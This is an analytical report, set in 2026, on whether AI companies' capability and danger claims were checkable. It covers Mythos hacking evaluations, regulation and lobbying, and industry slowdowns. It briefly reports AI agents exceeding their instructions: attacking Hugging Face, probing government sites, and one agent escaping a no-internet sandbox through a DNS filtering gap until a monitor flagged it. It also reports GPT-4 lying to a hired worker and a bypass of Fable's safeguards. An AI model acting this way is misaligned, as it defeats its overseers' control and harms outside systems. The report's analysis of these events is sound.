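The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos directly. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

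In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Epoch distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use a known flaw to attack a system. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which tested exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because some tests used an early version of Mythos and other tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

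The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded flaws of high or critical severity exceeded the 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch concluded that Mythos and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws. Mythos's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

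Individual projects had very different results. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, received five reports from Mythos. Only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Their lead saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which reported the Mozilla figures, did not say whether Mozilla had searched equally hard both times.

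### The missing false-positive rate

Anthropic partly answered Khlaaf's complaint on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 reports on open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent described real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4 percent as high or critical. In April, Carlini and colleagues had written that reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. The measures differ slightly, but the result from the larger sample is clearly weaker. The update did not compare Mythos with conventional security tools.

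Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, and 75 had been fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and objected to a company simply asking for trust. He called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch's review gives some support to his doubts about Mythos's advantage in finding flaws, but not to doubts about its advantage in exploiting them. Anthropic replied that repairs were slow because maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

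*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Garrity writes for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, and the ledger listed 2,736 of them. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity thought these figures cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of its findings were real.

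The ledger can't settle that, because most entries had no outcome yet. Withdrawn reports made up 9 percent of all entries, which fits Anthropic's rate if few others are withdrawn. They also made up 55 percent of entries with an outcome, but that figure probably exaggerates the problem, because withdrawing a report is quicker than fixing a flaw. The evidence on severity is clearer. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many as the ledger. He still considers tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws.

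### The general release

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable's safeguards block risky requests in areas such as hacking and biology, and that a weaker model answers most of them instead. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. It now said it was more confident in its safeguards. It had filed confidentially for its share sale just over a week before the release, so the timing could reflect greater confidence in the safeguards, the planned sale, or something else.

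Three days later, a US export control order forced Anthropic to take both models offline. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it replied that the demonstration of this method had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. This does not contradict the April warning, which was about a model without these safeguards. But Anthropic had described its models as a threat to national security, and it was now arguing that the government had overreacted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

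Anthropic later reported no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Even if outsiders could confirm this, it would not show what attackers would have done with an unrestricted model. A better test began in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Its release also confirmed Anthropic's prediction in April that such abilities would soon spread.

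### The December cryptography statement

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data private and to prove who sent it. In July 2026, Anthropic published two cryptographic weaknesses that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why outsiders can check some results of this kind more easily than others. If a method breaks a scheme completely, its discoverers can share a program that anyone can run. If it only speeds up a slow attack, experts have to check the mathematics, or at least the statement of a computer-checked proof.

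On 2 December, US agencies announced that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They released no program or proof, named no algorithm, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

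The US government described the danger in two ways on the same day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, while its joint statement with two other bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack needs further research or resources that very few people have. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies worked together to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

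The best outside support comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, The Record, 2026). The centre has no AI model to sell, and its experts can judge such a claim. But it had learned of the discovery from the US government. Its confirmation is strong evidence if its experts checked the mathematics themselves, but weaker if they relied on an American summary.

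Anthropic and OpenAI could have published a hash of their results, as Anthropic did in April, without revealing the method. They did not, so if they publish the work later, outsiders will have no public record to compare it with.

The statement was reassuring, so it is hard to describe as fear-based marketing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, put the companies' most reassuring phrase in the headline. But the companies had an interest in that message too. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which supports letting their own research continue.

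### What made a claim checkable

| Case | Claim | What the company held back | What outsiders could check | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | People could misuse its convincing text | The full model, for nine months | A small version at once, larger ones later | Convincing text, no strong evidence of misuse at the time |
| GPT-4 (2023) | It deceived a hired worker in a test | The prompts and human help, in its system card | The testers' transcripts | It did lie, but people had supplied the plan |
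| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | A leap in finding and exploiting software flaws | The model, except from selected organisations, and unfixed flaws | AISI's tests, benchmark scores, fixed flaws | A leap in exploiting, unclear for finding |
| Cryptography (2026) | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Algorithms, methods and dates | Almost nothing | Confirmed by a British agency, size of the threat unknown |

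These are four famous cases, so they can't show how often companies exaggerate. In each, the basic claim about the model's abilities was largely true, though severity ratings and retellings exaggerated it. It is much less clear whether the predictions of harm are correct.

Outsiders could check a model's abilities without public access to it. They learned a good deal about Mythos while it was still restricted, because AISI could design and run its own tests and publish the model's limits along with its scores. The GPT-4 transcripts were also useful, since they showed what people had told the model to do. Selected successes are much weaker evidence, even when every one is real, because they leave out the failures and what older tools would have found.

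The lack of that comparison is still the largest gap in the evidence on Mythos. A fair test would give Mythos, an older model and a conventional security tool the same software and budget, then have reviewers count the real flaws in each report without knowing which tool produced it. Anthropic has compared Mythos with its own earlier models on a private benchmark, but Epoch points out that the benchmark also measures skill at exploiting flaws.

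Predictions of harm are harder to check because the outcome depends on attackers and defenders as well as the model. A harmless release is also poor evidence that a company's caution was insincere. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse of GPT-2 at 10 percent (an invented figure), it would have expected a harmless release but might still have thought a delay worthwhile.

A company can have a commercial motive for publicizing a real ability. Project Glasswing introduced Mythos to some of the world's largest technology companies, and Anthropic had already set the price they would pay once their free credits ran out. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that companies write release documents mainly to attract customers and investors, but accepts that this does not make everything in them false. Schneier's view that Glasswing was excellent publicity is compatible with Epoch's view that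 the model was a large advance in exploiting software flaws.

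## Would rules against extreme risk protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they should restrain. A company can support a rule so expensive that small rivals cannot afford to comply, or one so weak that it changes very little, particularly if it overrides stricter rules elsewhere. The laws and bills of 2024 to 2026 contain better evidence that AI companies wanted weak rules than that they wanted expensive ones, though critics have mostly accused them of the latter.

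The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere campaigners can help companies get rules that protect them from competition. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave the ban a respectable justification. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because they could make more money on a day without legal competition.

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the "Baptists and bootleggers" comparison against AI executives. He cast people who sincerely fear catastrophe as the Baptists, and executives who expect regulation to keep out competitors as the bootleggers. But the comparison applies equally well to campaigns against regulation, in which very rich investors can use the plight of struggling start-ups as their respectable argument. Nor does it show whether a rule is good, since the rule's sincere supporters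 may be right.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose that testing, paperwork and lawyers cost every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with $68 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026, would hardly notice, but one with $50 million might give up. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

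| Yearly revenue | Everyone must comply | Smaller companies are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

With the exemption, the rule no longer keeps the start-up out. But a company just above the exemption threshold still pays a share of its revenue about 136 times as large as the share the biggest company pays, and mid-sized companies may be the most likely to challenge the leaders.

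Other costs grow with a company's revenue. Suppose a safety test delays a new model by a month, and the model would have raised sales by a tenth. Any company then loses about 0.8 percent of its yearly revenue. For the largest company, that is $567 million. A rule that can delay or stop a release can therefore cost a large company far more than paperwork does.

### Who the laws cover

Legislators often use the amount of computing that went into training a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. They count it in single arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and the usual American threshold is 10^26. The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, and on the policy framework that Anthropic turned into its draft bill.

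| Text | Who it covers | Who bears the cost | Open-weight developers | What large companies wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million to train, and some costly modified versions | Developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors | Partly responsible for what others do with modified copies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
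| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | Mainly developers with models above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Those developers | Same duties as closed developers | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | The same group, in its final version | Those developers | Same duties as closed developers | Opponents got compulsory outside evaluation removed. Anthropic supported the law |
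| Anthropic's draft, leaked in 2026 | In the underlying framework, developers above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Those developers, who would hire the evaluators | Nobody could recall published weights after a court order | Anthropic proposed it |

SB 1047 is the hardest of these to explain as a plan to protect the largest companies, because it would have imposed heavy duties, including the ability to shut a model down completely, and most of those companies fought it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI it would probably have covered, was a prominent exception. The bill could also have burdened start-ups. It had no revenue threshold, so it could have covered a young company with no sales that spent $100 million of investors' money on one model.

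It also posed a problem for anyone who publishes weights. The final text's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, but the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause a catastrophe. Because a developer cannot monitor copies of published weights, this duty would have been harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI.

SB 53 and RAISE require much less, mainly that developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's drafters removed the same requirement from RAISE, along with protection for whistleblowers. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law.

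A law that requires companies to do what they already do costs them very little. It still has some value, because companies can no longer quietly drop those practices when a competitor gets ahead. CSIS also offers a less suspicious explanation for the resemblance, which is that companies, academics and campaigners worked on all these rules at the same time, and often the same people worked on several of them.

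The thresholds cover few models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more above 10^25. The estimates probably miss some models because companies rarely publish these numbers. Still, the lower threshold in Anthropic's framework would cover many more models, and the framework's spending test would include a rich laboratory that has no product yet.

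### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers but would let those evaluators certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete for developers' business by offering "the least bothersome audits available".

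To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It would also have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

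The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override much the same laws but would require evaluators to be licensed. Hashim reports that only Anthropic's version would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

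The draft is especially hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public positions. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said regulators should be able to update the rules as technology advances. In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should leave state law alone unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The October draft would have overridden state laws while giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The framework did include court enforcement as one of several options.

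Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that some members would not pass a bill without limits on state regulation. He said the damage threshold came from California law. He also said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody could use it. He promised to revise the language on preemption.

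Mowshowitz replies that a court should hear the argument after the government has stopped the model, because a loss of control might be irreversible. Anthropic had a reason to fear that arrangement, since the government had forced two Anthropic models offline in June. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. He also thinks its provisions on security and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

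The draft is the best evidence of regulatory capture in these texts, but Anthropic would have benefited more from weak enforcement than from costs to small rivals. It also shows that a company's public proposals are a poor guide to what its staff ask for in private.

### Sacks's charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. He challenged AI companies again in September 2026.

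Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic's July 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* had said, before Sacks's criticism, that such rules should not apply to "start-ups and very small companies". In his September 2026 essay, Amodei listed accusations of regulatory capture among the drawbacks of calling for regulation.

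Anthropic has the better argument about small companies, at least for SB 53 and RAISE as signed. Sacks is right that Anthropic has influence. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped pass the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the Illinois law is stricter towards Anthropic than the other two, and a company that only wanted to burden others would probably not have backed it. The leaked draft, which came four months after that essay, would have overridden the Illinois law.

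OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction from the one Sacks's theory predicts. It called for licences for powerful models in 2023, when a licence might have protected its lead. By June 2026 the most detailed part of its policy proposal was preemption, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal gave much less detail on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would assess it.

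### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed that legislation should require:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- a way to control the overall pace of frontier AI.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes such rules in detail. Developers would assess models when training or internal use begins, rather than waiting for release. A government agency, or organisations it licensed, would test the models, and the government could block training runs as well as products. Evaluators embedded in the companies would work like bank examiners, with access similar to an employee's. An agency would also hold back any model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Parekh says this combination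 is close to a licence to train.

This is far stronger than the October draft. Amodei also wants states to be able to go further than federal law in most areas, and he says that compliance should not shield a company from liability.

The leading developers would reach the capability limits first, so the rules would initially slow Anthropic more than a company two years behind. Later the rules could protect Anthropic, because a newcomer would need approval from an agency that had already spent years working with the leaders, and an open-weight developer would have to prove that its model would be safe even if users removed the safeguards. Anthropic competes with open-weight models on price, so it would benefit commercially from that last requirement even if the safety argument for it is sound.

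Karpf (2026) had objected to Amodei's September plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he did not want the industry to police itself. Giving an agency power over training partly addresses his objection, provided the agency can hire people who understand frontier models and do not expect to work for Anthropic afterwards.

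Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the party's leaders have joined calls for legislation, though the White House may resist.

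### People who play down the danger

Nvidia sells the chips that train and run most frontier models, so a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for its product. Amodei suggested such a limit in September but now prefers capability thresholds, which Parekh considers much less threatening to Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Nvidia loses customers to export controls but gains them from open-weight models, because everyone who runs one needs hardware.

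Yann LeCun told a US senator in November 2025 that Anthropic was using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. His new company gives him a financial interest too. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt a young company like his, but a requirement to hold a licence to train models might not.

Investors are in a similar position. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns stakes in many AI companies, and rules that delay products or add costs would make those stakes less valuable. He has paid to oppose such rules, as his bootlegger theory predicts.

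### Election spending

The money goes largely through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network that backs politicians friendly to AI and opposes those it thinks are slowing the industry. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its first supporters.

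Public First launched a few months later to counter it and supports tighter rules. Amodei gave $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Anthropic employees have also been important donors. In the second quarter of 2026, they and the company's executives supplied much of the $3.4 million raised by one of Public First's super PACs (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

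| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by the group's own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Prominent donors | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman | Anthropic, its executives and employees |
| Spending by mid-2026 | Over $24 million | $20 million |

The totals come from an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu and are not strictly comparable. Citation Needed, which tracks election filings, counts only $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent by Leading the Future's super PACs. The article's larger figure may include pledges, and the network also has a nonprofit arm that does not disclose its donors. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, lists another $65 million in two Meta committees that had spent almost none of it.

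Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million. Sledge reports that the company barred the use of its money on elections. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million on opposite sides of Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature. Any legislator considering a similar bill could see how much campaign spending it might attract.

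They then became much more cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge attributes this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats did well across the country that year, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway.

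*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts total spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. Both industries did well in safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

Donors on both sides have money at stake. Lighter rules would mean lower costs for the companies that Leading the Future's donors own. Anthropic's employees own shares in a company that would have to obey the rules their donations support, though they could still gain if the rules slowed competitors more than Anthropic, or if customers came to trust regulated models. Brockman has funded the main campaign against strict regulation, but on the day Amodei published his five principles, Brockman and Sam Altman called in an essay for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that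 the essay gave government no role in enforcing those limits.

### What each side asks of government

Many people who hold the existential account want governments to stop the most dangerous work. Soares and Yudkowsky call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, while Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger models until people have better ways to control them. Some companies could support even a halt for profit, because today's leaders could keep selling their existing models without worrying about a better one. But Anthropic has promised to buy so much computing power that it needs its sales to keep growing fast, so profit would be an unlikely reason for it to support a long halt.

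The misuse account supports testing, audits and better security for model weights, as well as measures that have nothing to do with AI companies. In the second half of its framework, Anthropic asks governments for disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. These would help protect people whichever model an attacker used, including an open-weight one.

Critics who put present harms first, many of whom also hold the hype account, mostly want governments to enforce and extend ordinary law. Timnit Gebru wants existing liability rules to apply to AI companies, and Evan Greer wants regulation that holds them accountable for harm they have already done. Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages would support stronger protection for workers. These measures would impose costs on employers and companies that deploy AI, including many that SB 53 does not cover, as well as on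 the few that train frontier models.

Leading the Future and Sacks ask for restraint in regulating AI, preferably through one light federal law in place of many state ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not investors, also argue for restraint. They oppose strict licensing of models, partly because it would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and would rather strengthen society's defences.

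These programmes overlap more than the arguments between their supporters suggest. Gebru and Amodei both want companies to remain liable for harm. People worried about extinction and people who think the warnings are marketing both have reason to want independent evaluators in the laboratories, because they could expose an exaggerated claim as easily as a hidden danger. Whistleblower protection, which CSIS describes as effective and cheap, serves both groups. Both groups can also agree that Congress should not override state laws in exchange for a weak federal law, which is why the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft was so unpopular.

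Critics of corporate power and people who fear extreme risks disagree about open-weight models. A critic may want people to be able to run a model without Anthropic's permission, while someone who fears an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover wants somebody to be able to switch it off.

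## Did the companies act on their own warnings in 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. Because they lost little by saying so, what their companies gave up afterwards is better evidence of whether they meant it.

### How costly signals work

A costly signal is an action that requires a sacrifice that a speaker would not make without believing the message. Its value as evidence of belief depends on how much more often believers take it than non-believers.

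Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 companies believe their own warnings. If 90 percent of believers and 60 percent of non-believers would give a speech about the danger, 150 companies give it, and 90 of those are believers. Hearing the speech therefore raises an observer's estimate that a company believes its warning from 50 to 60 percent. An expensive step that 50 percent of believers and 10 percent of non-believers would take raises that estimate much further.

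| What the observer sees | Believers who fit, of 100 | Non-believers who fit, of 100 | Chance that the company believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| An expensive step | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| No expensive step | 50 | 90 | 36% |

A company's failure to act on its warnings lowers the chance that it believes them, but not close to zero, because half of the companies that believe their warnings don't act either. Those companies may expect a rival to go ahead without them.

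Real steps are harder to interpret. A company may take a step for another reason, such as to deal with an accident, and sometimes outsiders have only its word that it gave anything up. The step may also help it recruit, which offsets some of what it gave up. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks recruits to explain this to the companies they turned down.

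Proof that Dario Amodei believes every word of his warnings would not show that he is right, because sincere people are often wrong. Insiders' beliefs carry some weight, since insiders have seen models that nobody else has, but they also work with colleagues who share their fears.

### August and September 2026

OpenAI had already begun to slow down in August. On the 7th it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had a critical level of hacking ability, and it slowed work on the model (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). On the 18th it announced a wider pause, which *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) linked to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

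Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts. Some of that work had resumed, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

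On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

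Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He also gave his odds of extinction and wrote that the company was doing its best but had no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence, and that it was not clear it would find one. This would be a strange advertisement, because customers and investors would learn from it that the company does not know how to make its product's successors safe.

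That week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that AI companies might have to slow down because AI was doing more of the research and monitoring was becoming less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, 12 September. He thought calls to pause had made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He argued that current models were good enough to study, and that an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

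Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their offices and systems, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said the other two needed cooperation, and that limiting the pace did not mean halting training.

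Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Axios). Musk had also signed the 2023 pause letter but did not observe it, so his agreement is weak evidence of what he will do.

They also had a political reason to speak. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. A company that believed none of the warnings could still have preferred Amodei's plan to those measures.

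Not everyone joined in. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should make sure its own models were safe, and that legal liability already gave it a reason to. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, also quotes Altman explaining that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

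### The dare and the delayed listing

Late that Saturday night, David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Sacks had spent the day drawing attention to the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, so he was testing the companies' sincerity rather than asking for something he wanted.

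The test was reasonable, since companies that all slow down together keep their places, and endorsing a coordinated slowdown is therefore much less risky than slowing down alone. But Sacks overstated what failing the test would show. Amodei had said that the United States could slow down only by as much as its lead over China, and someone who believes that may sincerely fear AI and still refuse to let a rival get ahead.

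Altman also announced that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that the company had too much to do on safety and alignment, and that a listing now would come at an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Two weeks later OpenAI stopped training again. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again.

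Another incident had occurred on 20 September, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). An agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. OpenAI said it would abandon that training run and start a new one.

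OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If so, the pause began on the day of the incident, before the public announcement. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

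### What each step cost

The table sorts the main steps by how expensive they would have been for a company that did not believe its own warnings.

| Step | When the public learned of it | What the company gave up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' calls for a slower pace | 12 September | Very little | Cheap |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Some freedom over internal controls | Cheap |
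| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capability research | 30 November | A few days of faster research | Cheap |
| OpenAI's training pauses | August and September | Weeks of training and one abandoned run | Unclear |
| OpenAI's delayed listing | 12 September | Early access to public investors | Unclear |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | September | Secrecy, to an unknown degree | Unclear |
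| Anthropic's pause in general releases | 30 November | Sales of new models | Unclear, costly if it lasts |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model | 30 November | Part of its lead | Costly, if the account is accurate |

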